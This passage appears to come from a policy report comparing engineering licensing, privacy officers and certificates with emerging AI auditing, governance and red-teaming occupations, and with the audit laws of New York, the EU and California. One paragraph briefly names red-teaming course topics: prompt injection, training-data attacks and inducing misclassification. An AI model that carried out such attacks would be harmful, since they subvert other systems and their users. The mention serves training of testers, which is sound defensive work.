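American engineering licensing began in Wyoming as a response to bad maps. When Clarence Johnston became state engineer in 1903, anyone who wanted to irrigate with state water had to file a map of the streams and canals involved. McGuirt (2007) recounts in *The Professional Engineering Century* that lawyers, notaries and other untrained people were drawing these maps, and the state's water records suffered. Johnston and several colleagues wrote a bill requiring anyone who offered services to the public as an engineer or land surveyor to register with a board of examiners. It became law in 1907, and Johnston told a friend that the maps improved within a few months.

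Some leading engineers did not want this protection. The American Society of Civil Engineers thought its members could regulate themselves, and it helped defeat licensing bills in four states between 1909 and 1911, according to Swenty and Swenty's *A Study of EAC-ABET Civil Engineering Accreditation Curriculum Requirements and Exemption Provisions* (2023).

Disasters weakened the opposition to licensing engineers. In 1928 the St. Francis Dam north of Los Angeles collapsed and, by McGuirt's count, killed more than 500 people. California created a licensing board the next year. In March 1937 a gas leak blew up a school in New London, Texas, and killed about 300. The state legislature passed a registration act as emergency legislation, and the governor signed it that May. *The Texas Engineering License* (2013), which reproduces the state board's account, attributes the act to concern that the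 public could not tell who was qualified. But more than half the states had licensing laws by 1933, so the Texas explosion sped up a campaign that was already succeeding. In 1947 Montana became the last state to pass a licensing law.

Public safety was never the only motive for engineering registration laws. David Steinman, a bridge builder who founded the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), said openly that the laws were also needed "for the protection of the good name of the profession". His remark fits Larson's idea of the professional project.

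An engineer now needs a license to work as a consultant, submit plans to a public authority or take charge of engineering work. School of PE's *The Historical Evolution of Professional Engineering Licensure* (2022) reports that a professional society's code of ethics tells engineers to hold paramount the public's safety, health and welfare. Consultants can act on this duty because a developer can't get a bridge design approved without a licensed engineer's seal. An engineer who thinks the design is unsafe can withhold the seal, and a replacement who provides it could lose their own license.

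### The industrial exemption

Most American engineers work outside the licensing system. Swenty and Swenty describe how, from 1940, industrial companies stopped opposing licensing laws and instead asked for exemptions for their staff. Golden (2017), in *NSPE Makes Progress in Campaign Against Exemptions*, mentions a common view that industry accepted the laws in exchange for the exemption. In Texas, for example, engineers can work without a license if they are full-time employees, work only on their employer's facilities or products, and don't call themselves engineers outside the company.

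Swenty and Swenty read the engineering licensing laws and rules of all 50 states as of January 2023 and found 49 distinct exemptions. Thirty-eight states exempted engineers in manufacturing, and 32 exempted those at private utilities. Arkansas had the fewest exemptions (three) and Virginia the most (26). NSPE's *Professional Regulation* puts the number of licensed engineers at more than 500,000, or about 28% of all engineers.

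Supporters of the exemption argue that a manufacturer is already liable for its products, so licensing each engineer adds cost without adding safety. They also complain that the rules differ between states. The mechanical engineers' society, ASME (2014), said it would reconsider its support for the exemption if most licensing boards made it easy to carry a license from one state to another. Critics reply that the exemption removes protection where commercial pressure is strongest. *Engineering Licensing-Exemptions Put the Public at Unnecessary Risk*, an article in Machine Design, contends that employers of exempt engineers tend to develop cultures that put profit first.

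Swenty and Swenty call the exemption a significant factor in several disasters, including the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Challenger is weaker evidence than it seems, because engineers at the company that made the shuttle's booster rockets did object to the launch, and their managers overruled them. A license would have changed the outcome only if the launch had legally required a licensed engineer's approval.

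In September 2018, a gas company in Massachusetts replaced an old main without accounting for the pressure-sensing lines attached to it. The resulting surge in pressure started fires and explosions that killed one person. Gas projects were exempt from the requirement that a licensed engineer approve the plans. The National Transportation Safety Board (2019) asked 31 states to end this exemption, and Massachusetts changed its law. In Congress, the sponsor of a similar federal measure removed it so that the rest of his bill could join a larger pipeline bill, according to the National Society of Professional Engineers. Exempt employers kept most of their exemptions even after a fatal accident.

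### The attempt to license software engineers

In June 1998 the Texas Board of Professional Engineers recognized software engineering as a discipline it would license. Speed (1999) explains why in *What Do You Mean I Can't Call Myself a Software Engineer*. Texas law already restricted the word "engineer", and so many programmers used it that enforcing the restriction could have caused them hardship. The law also already counted writing software for machinery or power systems as engineering. No suitable exam existed, so the board asked for a relevant degree, 16 years of experience (12 for holders of an accredited engineering degree) and nine references, five of them from licensed engineers.

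The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a leading society of computer scientists, opposed the plan. Its council resolved in May 1999 that licensing was premature and would not make software more reliable. In June 2000 the ACM withdrew from a joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society because the committee had become too closely tied to the licensing effort, according to the association's magazine, Communications of the ACM.

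The main objection to licensing software engineers was that nobody knew how to test whether someone could write safe software. "We do not have building codes for programs," the magazine argued in *Not Now, Not Like This*, and a license would lead the public to think otherwise. An ACM task force under John Knight and Nancy Leveson gave more practical reasons in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed*. Every applicant would have to pass a general engineering exam that covered fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. Exams took about three years to update, which was too slow for computing, and most states' licenses lasted for life. After legal challenges from candidates, the exams had become entirely multiple-choice, which the task force thought unsuitable for judging work on safety-critical systems.

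The task force's most damaging point was that, under the industrial exemption, nearly everyone who wrote safety-critical software, including code for pacemakers and aircraft, would not need the license because they worked for a company or the government. The license would cover consultants and teachers.

Both camps had interests at stake. *Not Now, Not Like This* suggested that bodies funded by license fees saw software as a growth area, but ACM's members also stood to gain by staying out of the engineers' jurisdiction. Later events supported the skeptics who doubted the license would matter. In *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing*, two professors who had opposed licensing from the start reviewed the results after four years. They found practically no effect, and none of their students had asked about the license.

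A national licensing exam for software engineers was first offered in 2013. It had drawn 81 candidates in five sittings when NCEES, the council of state licensing boards, decided to end it after April 2019. IEEE-USA attributed the low turnout partly to the general engineering exam, which many competent software engineers had no preparation for. Britain's experience suggests that an easier exam would not have been enough. By 1999, British software engineers had been able to gain chartered status for almost a decade, but few had applied because employers seldom asked for it. Employers have little reason to pay extra for a license when they can lawfully hire unlicensed staff, and the Texas plan did not change this.

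### Privacy officers

Privacy officers, by contrast, had an association and a certificate before most of the law arrived. A number of American companies began to appoint chief privacy officers around 2000, as online businesses gathered more personal data. The advertising company DoubleClick hired one that year, after a public outcry over its plan to link people's browsing to their names and catalog purchases. The association, IAPP, was founded in 2000 and introduced its first certificate in 2004. Few laws required such a post, though Germany had obliged many companies to have a data protection officer since the late 1970s, and American health privacy rules made hospitals and insurers name a privacy official from 2003.

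The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) made the job compulsory at many more organizations in May 2018. Public authorities must appoint a data protection officer, and so must organizations whose core business involves monitoring people or handling sensitive data on a large scale. IAPP says the privacy profession was already growing fast but was unprepared for the surge in demand this requirement created. It estimates that the resulting shortage is still tens of thousands of qualified people worldwide.

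IAPP concludes that AI governance should professionalize before the laws arrive, so that companies don't spend years catching up. It sells training and certificates, so it would benefit if companies took that advice. Its own account also gives the legal mandate a larger role than certification. About fourteen years of certification may have prepared more people for the GDPR, but it did not persuade most companies to create the job of privacy officer.

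Privacy officers never excluded other occupations from their work. The GDPR requires expert knowledge of data protection law and practice but doesn't specify a degree, exam or register. A lawyer, a security manager or an outside contractor can hold the post, so IAPP's certificate is useful but not required. The legal protection comes with the post, so officers lose it when they leave.

EU law forbids employers to give data protection officers instructions about how to perform their tasks or to dismiss them for performing those tasks, which is more protection than exempt engineers can rely on. But the officers have only what Abbott called an advisory role, so the organization can record their objection and go ahead anyway.

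### How the three compare with AI oversight

| | Accountants | Engineers | Privacy officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What created the demand | Insolvency and company laws; in the US, the 1929 crash and the securities acts | Poor irrigation maps, then fatal disasters | Online data collection, then the GDPR |
| Rivals | Government auditors and company controllers; lawyers had left insolvency work alone | Lawyers, notaries and untrained surveyors | None displaced; lawyers and security staff share the work |
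| Legal protection | A protected title and a compulsory audit | A license for work offered to the public, with wide exemptions for employees | A compulsory post in some organizations, open to people without a set qualification |
| Independence from whoever pays | Can dissent in the report, but the company hires the auditor | Consultants can withhold a seal; exempt employees have no such power | Protected from instructions and dismissal over their tasks, but without a veto |

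AI governance officers most resemble privacy officers, and many of them do both jobs. They have a professional association and a certificate, they work inside the companies they oversee, and few laws yet require companies to employ them. The GDPR's effect on privacy officers suggests that a legal mandate could quickly increase the number of these jobs without requiring any particular qualification.

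AI auditors resemble American accountants in 1932. Some companies already buy audits, though few have to, and they choose their own auditors. Like Carter, AI auditors distinguish outsiders from employees and cite their position outside the firm as proof of independence. Red-teamers and evaluators on a developer's staff are in a similar position to engineers employed by manufacturers. If a state licensed red-teamers and copied the industrial exemption, it would regulate consultants but not the employees who test the most powerful models before release.

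The comparison with accountants fails first on the number of clients. Carter argued for private auditors because American companies were so numerous and varied that they would have swamped a government office. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so an evaluator who loses one as a client may struggle to replace it. Having so few developers also makes public auditors more practical than they were in 1933, although a government would probably have to pay far more than usual to recruit them. The thousands of banks, hospitals and employers that merely use AI are more like the market Carter described, and private auditors are much harder to do without there.

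In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing regimes, most of them American, in fields such as aviation, telecommunications and company accounts. Public bodies did more of the auditing where potential harm was severe, information was sensitive, claims were expensive to verify and a few firms dominated. On that basis, they recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests of advanced AI models, and that private auditors handle most governance audits under public oversight. The study is a guide to what governments have thought necessary, but it did not measure which arrangement works better, so it does not show what keeps auditors honest.

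Fast-changing methods make licensing harder for AI oversight than it was for bridge building. The physics of a loaded beam stays the same throughout an engineer's career, but a method for attacking one AI model may be useless against its successor. ACM's complaint about three-year exam cycles and lifelong licenses therefore applies more strongly to AI oversight. Regular retesting would help, but people would still have to agree on what to test.

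Congress gave accountants their mandate when they had no agreed definition of an audit, so the lack of settled standards is less decisive than ACM's argument implies. But accountants worked from ledgers kept in a common form and could check a cash balance with the bank, whereas AI auditors have no equivalent record that shows whether a model is safe. Congress also created an agency with the power to decide disputes over accounting methods, though the agency seldom used that power at first. If a law made AI audits compulsory without giving anyone such a power, auditors and clients would have to agree on the criteria between themselves, and a client who disliked strict criteria could hire a different auditor.

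## Which groups now claim AI oversight work

A company that wants its AI checked can hire an accountant, an IT auditor, a certification body, a machine-learning specialist or a security tester. No occupation has an exclusive legal right to do the work, and people in each tend to look for the faults they already know how to find. Accountants emphasize their licenses and independence rules, evaluators emphasize their knowledge of models, and privacy professionals already hold many governance jobs.

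### Accountants

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) claims expertise in a method more than in AI. In *A new frontier*, a Journal of Accountancy article written by a member of the institute's staff, Carrie Kostelec of AICPA argues that CPAs can give assurance on many subjects because the same rigorous process applies to all of them. A CPA has a state license, which requires a degree, an exam and supervised experience. For AI work, the CPA's team must also include people who understand code, data security and testing.

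The nearest model for accountants is the SOC report, which a CPA writes for firms after examining the controls at a company that handles their data. The accounting firm EY has been adapting such reports to cover an AI system from development to retirement. A 2025 paper by EY and ACCA, an international accountancy body based in London, divided AI assessments into checks on governance, conformity with rules, and performance. Accountants therefore hope to assess how AI systems perform as well as inspect procedures.

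Accountants also have the most developed rulebook. In *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, Brown (2026) argues that ISAE 3000, an international accounting standard for assurance on anything other than past financial figures, already settles much of what AI auditors are debating. The standard separates five roles: the company responsible for a system, whoever measures it, whoever commissions the work, the practitioner who gives an opinion, and the people who rely on that opinion. The practitioner needs criteria precise enough to test, such as whether selection rates for different groups stay within a stated tolerance, rather than a general claim that the system is fair.

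One organization can fill several of these roles, or different organizations can split them. For example, a machine-learning firm could measure how often a hiring tool rejects women, and an accountant could sign the opinion on those measurements. Abbott would call the firm subordinate to the accountant, even though the firm would do most of the technical work.

The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires audits of the largest online platforms, under rules the European Commission modeled on the assurance standard ISAE 3000. Shea Brown, who runs the algorithm-auditing firm BABL AI, says the big accounting firms could handle procedural questions, such as whether a platform had a process for managing risk. But he says the field was not ready to judge how the algorithms behaved, and each firm had to invent its own criteria. Brown has a stake in this diagnosis because his firm lobbied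 for the ISAE 3000 approach and sells the technical work that was missing, though the lack of criteria is a problem for his firm too.

### IT auditors

ISACA, whose members already audit companies' computer systems, introduced a certificate called Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) in 2025. It justifies the certificate partly by saying that AI brings new risks and that IT auditors do not widely understand the technology.

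Only people who are already auditors or accountants can get the AAIA. According to ISACA's *AI auditing needs leaders. Become one*, candidates need either CISA, its main certificate for IT auditors, or another listed qualification and a role in IT audit or advice. The list covers American CPAs, internal auditors, and members of ACCA and ICAEW. Years spent testing language models do not qualify a researcher. This is a small example of closure. It also makes accountants and IT auditors partners as much as rivals, since an accountant can add ISACA's certificate to an existing license.

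The exam has 90 multiple-choice questions and doesn't require candidates to find a fault in a working model. Governance and risk make up 33% of it, AI operations 46%, and auditing tools and techniques 21%. The last part is mostly about using AI in an auditor's own work rather than auditing AI systems. Holders must follow a code of ethics, and ISACA can revoke the certificate of anyone who breaks it.

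More than 151,000 people hold CISA, according to ISACA's list of its certificates. The list gives no figure for the AAIA. It also includes newer certificates in AI security management and AI risk.

### Privacy professionals

IAPP introduced its AI Governance Professional certificate (AIGP) in 2024. Anyone can take the exam, whatever their education or experience. IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026) describes the certificate as evidence of a "fundamental understanding" of the field. That is a modest claim, but employers may treat the certificate as proof of competence.

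IAPP is still working out what the job is, though it had been certifying people for about two years when it published Casovan's *AI Governance Skills Framework* in September 2026. In it, Casovan asks who AI governance professionals are, what they do, and whether every organization needs an AI governance manager. The framework then separates the executives who answer for AI from the staff who do the daily work.

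It also has a new competitor in ISACA. *AI Training Critical as Governance Challenges Grow* (Maundrill, 2026) reported in October 2026 that ISACA was adding a certificate in AI governance. Both associations have established exam businesses and now want to certify the same people, but neither can stop an employer from hiring someone without a certificate.

### Certification bodies

Certification bodies have the strictest written requirements for their auditors. These bodies assess a company's AI management system against ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025 (ISO, 2025), sets rules for the certification bodies themselves, and national accreditation services check whether they follow those rules.

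India's accreditation board reproduces many of the clauses in NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist for applicants. Each auditor needs:

- professional education or training equivalent to a university education
- four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI
- 24 hours of training in auditing AI management systems
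- ten days of auditing, or three full management-system audits, within the past five years

An auditor must get this experience under a more senior auditor. Team leaders need more experience, but until the end of 2027 they can substitute information-security audits for AI audits, presumably because few people have done enough AI audits.

The rules also bar a certification body from advising its certification clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk, or carrying out their internal audits under another name. Before the audit, the client must say whether it will withhold anything confidential, such as source code or raw data. If the certification body can't do an adequate audit without that material, it must not start. The certificate must state that it does not authorize the client to label any product, process or service as certified.

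UKAS, the British accreditation service, had seven certification bodies close to approval in September 2025 and 12 more applying. It approved BSI, the British standards body, first. By March 2026, BSI (2026) also had American and Dutch accreditation. DEKRA (2025) and DQS, two other certification companies, have American accreditation. Canada's accreditor approved its first applicant against a draft of ISO/IEC 42006 rather than waiting for the final standard, according to IAF (2025), the international forum for accreditors.

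The number of certified companies is harder to establish. ISO's survey of certificates for 2024 covers 16 standards but not ISO/IEC 42001 (summarized in Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024*, 2025). BSI, which sells ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, reports that 26% of organizations are taking steps to align with the standard, but a company can do that without applying for a certificate.

Individuals can also get accredited certificates. PECB offers a Lead Auditor certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 under UKAS accreditation, and TRECCERT offers one under American accreditation. These certificates fill part of the gap DSIT described in 2025, but they cover auditing management systems, so a holder may never have tested a model.

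| | AAIA | AIGP | Auditor under ISO/IEC 42006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | An auditing or accounting qualification | Open to anyone | University-level education and relevant work experience |
| Test | 90 questions in 2.5 hours | 100 questions in 2.75 hours | Training and supervised audits |
| Fee (US dollars) | 459 for members, 599 for others, plus 50 to apply | 649 for members, 799 for others | No standard fee |
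| Upkeep | 10 hours of AI education a year and an active underlying qualification | 20 education credits every two years and a maintenance fee | Continuing training and audits |

The table's rules for maintaining certification come from ISACA's *How to get AAIA certified* and IAPP's *AIGP Exam*. They partly address the ACM's old complaint about lifelong engineering licenses, but ten hours of continuing education a year is still very little for a field that changes so fast.

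### Computing societies and new audit associations

BCS, Britain's chartered computing society, has argued that everyone in high-stakes technology jobs, including those in AI, should be a registered professional who meets independent standards of competence and ethics. It can grant chartered status to IT professionals, but few British software engineers took this up in the 1990s. It also sells introductory certificates in AI, but these test general knowledge.

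The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors (IAAA) began in late 2023 with a narrower purpose. Its leading members included Brown and Gemma Galdon-Clavell, whose consultancy Eticas also sells audits. IAPP reported at the time that the association planned to offer training, then set certification standards, and eventually investigate members who broke the rules. In May 2026 Brown wrote that it was still developing a code of conduct and a way to recognize training courses. The founders' commercial interest fits Larson's account of how occupations build a market, but they also had a public-interest reason. Galdon-Clavell said that clients had bought software to find and reduce bias, and that her firm had to tell them the software didn't do this.

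ForHumanity, an American nonprofit, relies on volunteers to write detailed audit criteria based on existing laws, and trains auditors to apply them. BABL AI offers its own auditor certificate. An aspiring AI auditor can choose among courses from at least four organizations, and employers have no easy way to compare them.

### Evaluators and red-teamers

Specialist frontier evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research have no widely recognized certificate. They claim to know how to draw out a model's full abilities and how to tell a real failure from one caused by a badly designed test. They support this claim with published research and earlier evaluations, which other researchers can criticize. This may be better evidence of skill than a multiple-choice exam, but few people outside the field can judge it.

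Red-teamers mostly come from security testing or machine learning, and training companies have begun to offer them courses. Hack The Box, which teaches hacking through practical exercises, developed an AI red-teaming course with Google. The published syllabus covers prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model reads), attacks on training data, and ways to make a model misclassify its inputs. Practical exercises suit the job because students can see whether an attack worked. But success against a practice system is weaker evidence that a red-teamer would notice an unfamiliar kind of failure or describe its severity fairly to a client.

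### One résumé screener, three audits

Suppose a retailer uses software to score résumés, and its recruiters read only those above a cutoff. The software passes 600 of 2,000 men (30%) and 510 of 2,000 women (25.5%). The women's rate is 85% of the men's, which is above the four-fifths mark.

An accountant would begin with what management says about the software. The retailer might say that it tests for bias every quarter, that a manager approves each change to the model, and that the ratio stays above 0.80. The accountant would sample the change records, confirm that the tests took place, and recalculate the ratio. If everything checked out, the accountant would issue a clean report, even though the 0.80 threshold came from the retailer's own policy. Danielle Supkis Cheek of the audit-software company Caseware, quoted by the Journal of Accountancy, uses the term "scope negotiation" for the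 stage when a vendor considers its risks, which later helps determine the criteria.

A machine-learning evaluator would experiment on the software, perhaps by copying several hundred résumés, changing one detail at a time and comparing the scores. Suppose that replacing a man's name with a woman's barely changes the score, but adding a two-year employment gap lowers it sharply, and more women than men have such gaps. The evaluator would report that the software penalizes career breaks and might recommend retraining it. If the software used a language model, the evaluator would also score each résumé several times, since the answers could vary. Brown points out that nobody has settled how many runs are enough.

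A discrimination lawyer would think about the women the software rejected. Under US federal law, a ratio above four-fifths does not rule out a discrimination claim. If the software passed men and women at the same underlying rate, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in 500 times, and a court could accept that as evidence of a discriminatory effect. The retailer would then have to show that penalizing career breaks is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even if it did, the women could win by showing that the retailer refused to adopt an equally useful method that would have rejected fewer of them.

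The lawyer therefore needs to know whether people with career breaks do worse in the job. The accountant had no reason to ask, and the evaluator could not find out by testing the software alone. A lawyer advising the retailer would also normally keep the findings confidential, so the rejected applicants might never learn of them.

Accountants, evaluators and lawyers could all do competent work and reach different conclusions about the same software. If accountants set the standard for such audits, retailers would put their effort into records and controls. If evaluators set it, retailers would have to let them experiment on the software. If lawyers set it, retailers would collect evidence on job performance. Brown warns that an ISO/IEC 42001 audit would not catch a biased hiring model.

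A mixed team could cover all of this, but someone would still have to set the scope of its work. That scope also depends on how much access the company is willing to give. Davis and colleagues cite an audit of the hiring platform Pymetrics that covered only one product because the auditors could not get the access they needed to examine more.

### How far each occupation has come

Wilensky's steps give a rough measure of progress.

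| Step | Governance | Audit | Red-teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time work | Yes, but often part of a privacy or legal job | Yes, in specialist and general firms | Yes, at developers and security firms |
| Training | Courses and competing exams | Many courses, with no common standard | Practical commercial courses |
| Association | A privacy body that has expanded into AI | Several, none dominant | None of its own |
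| Legal protection | No reserved title or work | Some required audits, but no reserved work | No reserved title or work |
| Code of ethics | No shared code for the job | Codes tied to particular certificates | No shared code for the job |

AI governance has probably come furthest as a career. Companies recognize the job, and an established association supports it. But it looks more like a specialty that several occupations share than a new profession. Many of the people who do it are privacy officers or lawyers with an extra duty, and they could keep their original profession if AI governance disappeared.

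Auditing has more of the institutions that Wilensky described, but they belong to different groups. The ISO route comes closest to a qualified occupation because it combines education, experience and supervised practice with outside checks on the employer. But it qualifies people to examine how a company manages AI, while the people best able to test a model often have no auditing qualification. Brown concedes that the field has not worked out how to combine auditing and model-testing skills.

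Red-teaming has the weakest claim to be a separate profession. Security testers already have bodies such as CREST, a nonprofit that accredits testing firms and holds them to a code of conduct, and AI red-teaming could become one of their specialties. The main obstacle is that many AI failures have nothing to do with security. For example, a security tester has no special ability to judge whether a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice.

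In Abbott's legal arena, no group has won control, though accountants have already disputed the terms of a Californian registry of AI auditors. Public opinion probably favors accountants, since British business leaders are far more familiar with compliance audits than with red-teaming. In the workplace, privacy and legal staff have taken on much of the governance work, while evaluators and red-teamers do the tests that accountants can't. Most likely, accountants and certification bodies will examine procedures and technical specialists will examine models. This division would be unstable wherever a customer wanted a single opinion on whether a system was safe, because both groups would want to provide it.

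AI auditors share few practices or standards, which is the strongest evidence against calling their work a profession. In the August 2026 review by Davis and colleagues, most of the audits lacked an external, independent auditor, and nearly three-quarters used an internal approach. More than half of the documents did not specify an auditor's role. The audits assessed 33 different qualities, and fewer than 5% of the documents referred to an established standard or certification. Aerospace auditors, by contrast, must complete set training before working under the American certification system.

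Most of the documents in the review were proposals for one kind of audit. The search, done in November 2024, covered mainly academic databases, so it would have missed much commercial work and everything done under ISO/IEC 42006. The review therefore can't show what share of all AI audits lack an outside auditor. It is better evidence that the researchers who design these audits had not agreed on who should carry them out or what to look for. A professional body would need that agreement before it could call any member's audit substandard.

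## What the law asks of AI auditors

Lawmakers began passing laws on AI audits before auditors had agreed on how to do them. New York City required an independent auditor in a 2021 hiring law, and the European Union did the same for large online platforms in 2022. California and Illinois passed laws on AI audits in 2026. These laws define independence in quite different ways, but nearly all of them let the audited firm choose and pay its auditor.

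### New York City's hiring tools

Local Law 144 bars an employer from using an automated tool to screen job applicants, or staff seeking promotion, unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. Most of the audit consists of comparing selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that posts a ratio of 0.50 between two groups' selection rates has still complied, although rejected applicants may be able to use that figure as evidence if they sue.

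Under the city's rules, an independent auditor is a person or group capable of objective and impartial judgment on everything the audit covers. Auditors do not need a qualification and do not have to register. The rules exclude anyone who has helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, anyone who works for the employer or the vendor during the audit, and anyone with a direct or material indirect financial interest in either company. A data scientist who left the vendor last week could therefore audit one of its tools, as long as they had never worked on it. The audit fee evidently does not count as a financial interest, since employers and vendors hire their own auditors.

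For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices. Fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit, but this doesn't show how many broke the law, because the city's rules don't cover every tool. They cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether their tool meets this test, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, uses no such tool, or has decided that the rules don't cover its tool.

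The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, with fines of up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of that enforcement, which found that the department had received only two complaints about hiring tools. The department had checked 32 companies and identified one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. Three-quarters of the staff's test calls to the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools were misdirected.

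Relying on complaints was unlikely to work because applicants seldom know that software has rejected them. The enforcement is also aimed at employers, so an auditor who had a forbidden tie to the vendor or got the arithmetic wrong would have little to fear from it.

### Europe's platform audits

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. They must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises, and must not try to influence the result. The audits apply to AI because they cover how a platform manages the risks from its recommendation algorithms.

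The company picks the auditor, but the Act's rules on ties between them are much more detailed than New York's. An audit firm cannot have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to sell any in the 12 months after it. It can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and its fee can't depend on the result. The firm must also have proven expertise in risk management, technical competence, and a record of objectivity, which it can support by following a recognized code or standard.

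No authority licenses firms based on this list. Instead, the platform has to check that its auditor qualifies, which is strange because the platform is the auditor's client.

The auditor concludes with a positive, positive with comments, or negative opinion. Unless the opinion is positive, the platform has a month to explain how it will respond to the recommendations or why it won't follow them. The report goes to the European Commission and a national regulator, and the platform must publish it within three months, with confidential material removed. Researchers can therefore read and criticize these audits, as Brown has done. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Act. It has far less power over auditors. It can require them to supply information and fine them for false answers.

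### Notified bodies under the EU AI Act

The AI Act borrows from an older European system of product approval, in which "notified bodies" assess products such as lifts and heart valves before they go on sale. A notified body is an organization, often a private certification company, that a national authority has approved to do these assessments.

Under the EU AI Act, notified bodies must be independent of the company that provides the AI system they assess, of anyone else with an economic interest in it, and of the provider's competitors. The body, its managers and its assessors cannot help design, develop, market or use high-risk AI systems, or do consultancy that would compromise their judgment. Much of the British assurance market would struggle to meet this rule, because many suppliers build AI themselves. The national authority examines a body's competence before approving it, monitors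 it afterward, and can withdraw the approval.

The provider still chooses among the approved ("notified") bodies and pays the one it picks. But it has to declare that it has not applied to another body for the same assessment, and notified bodies must tell each other about approvals they refuse. Both rules make it harder to shop around for a lenient assessor. The provider has no choice when police, immigration or asylum authorities are going to use a biometric system that needs outside assessment, because a public authority then does the assessment.

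The system's main weakness is its limited reach. The Act classes AI for hiring, credit scoring and exam grading as high-risk but lets providers assess their own products. New York, by contrast, would require an independent auditor for a résumé screener. Biometric systems need a notified body mainly when the provider has not fully applied the official technical standards. AI inside a regulated product, such as a medical device, goes through the checks that product already needed.

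The rules for approving notified bodies have applied since August 2025. But the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk rules that would bring these bodies customers, according to *The National Law Review* (2026). The high-risk rules now start on December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and biometrics, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

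### California's registry of AI auditors

California has gone further than any of these in regulating auditors as an occupation. On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills that the trade publication CIO Dive described as a framework for independent evaluation and audits. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the first, AB 1405. *AB 1405* (2026), a bill-tracking page from the Californian news organization CalMatters, reproduces the bill's final text and earlier versions.

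The state's Government Operations Agency must open a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit". A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs for its AI to comply with state law.

Earlier drafts defined the term as an independent third-party audit required by state statute. In July, California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) pointed out that no such statute existed. The final wording could also cover audits that companies buy voluntarily. For example, large frontier developers in California must publish a safety framework and follow it, so a developer that paid a firm to check its compliance would presumably have to use a registered firm. The reference to controls and processes fits accountants and certification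 bodies, but it is less clear that evaluators who measure what a model can do, or red-teamers who attack it, would have to register.

The registry does not test anyone's competence. An auditor supplies:

- a business name and contact details
- a list of the California laws it audits against
- any certificates or accreditations it holds
- a description of its services in up to 500 words
- a standard operating procedure, with trade secrets blacked out if necessary

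An auditor with no certificates can leave that item empty. According to a legislative analysis of an earlier version, which CalMatters also reproduces, enrollment involved no evaluation or endorsement of the auditor. The final law requires the agency to post a disclaimer that registration is not an endorsement. An earlier draft required the operating procedure to include enough detail for an outsider to judge whether the audits met recognized standards. Under the final version, auditors need only refer to any standards they apply and describe the basis for any claims that their methods are accurate or reliable.

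The law requires a firm to assign people who together have the skills for the job, but the firm itself decides whether they do. The agency would probably learn that they lacked those skills only after something had gone wrong.

#### The independence rules

The independence rules are more substantial. Suppose a consultancy wants to audit a lender's controls over its credit-scoring model. It can't take the job if it designed those controls, because it would be checking its own work. It also can't assign someone who ran the lender's model-approval team eight months ago, since the law excludes people who had material responsibility for the audited subject within the past year, but it could assign a former cashier. During the audit, nobody on the team may discuss, apply for or accept a job at the lender.

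The restriction on jobs ends with the audit, so an auditor could sign a favorable report and apply for a job with the client days later. Earlier versions of AB 1405 barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* describes this ban as a way to prevent collusion. Senators removed it in August 2026. California law voids most agreements that stop people from changing jobs, and the draft had to override that rule expressly, which may have made the ban harder to defend. The remaining restriction covers explicit job negotiations but not an auditor who writes a favorable report in the hope of a later offer.

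The law also bans audits where the auditor has a financial, business, employment or other tie that could reasonably be expected to impair its judgment. Under the law, reasonable pay for the audit is not, by itself, such a tie. Without that clause, somebody could have argued that every client-paid auditor was breaking the law. Because of the words "by itself", an auditor that got 80% of its income from one client might still fail the general test. The law sets no limit on that share, so the agency or a court would have to decide.

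| | New York City | EU platform audits | California's AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier work for the client | Barred if the auditor helped develop, use or distribute the tool | Related services barred for 12 months | Barred if the auditor would be checking its own work |
| Other services after the audit | No limit | Related services barred for 12 months | No limit |
| Fee that depends on the result | No express ban | Banned | No express ban |
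| Longest run with one client | No limit | Ten years | No limit |
| Who gets the findings | The public, as a summary | Regulators and the public | The client |

The last row of the table matters for enforcement. Under California's AB 1405, an auditor must give the client a signed report covering the scope, the results, any weaknesses and how to fix them, and any gaps in the auditor's access. The auditor must keep the records for ten years, but AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish the report or send it to the state.

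The agency can investigate an auditor when someone reports a violation. It can then remove the auditor from the registry, after giving it a chance to fix the problem, and refer the case to the attorney general. People who don't see an audit report can't easily tell whether it was too lenient, so the most useful complaints will probably come from the audit firm's own employees, whom the law protects from retaliation if they report their employer.

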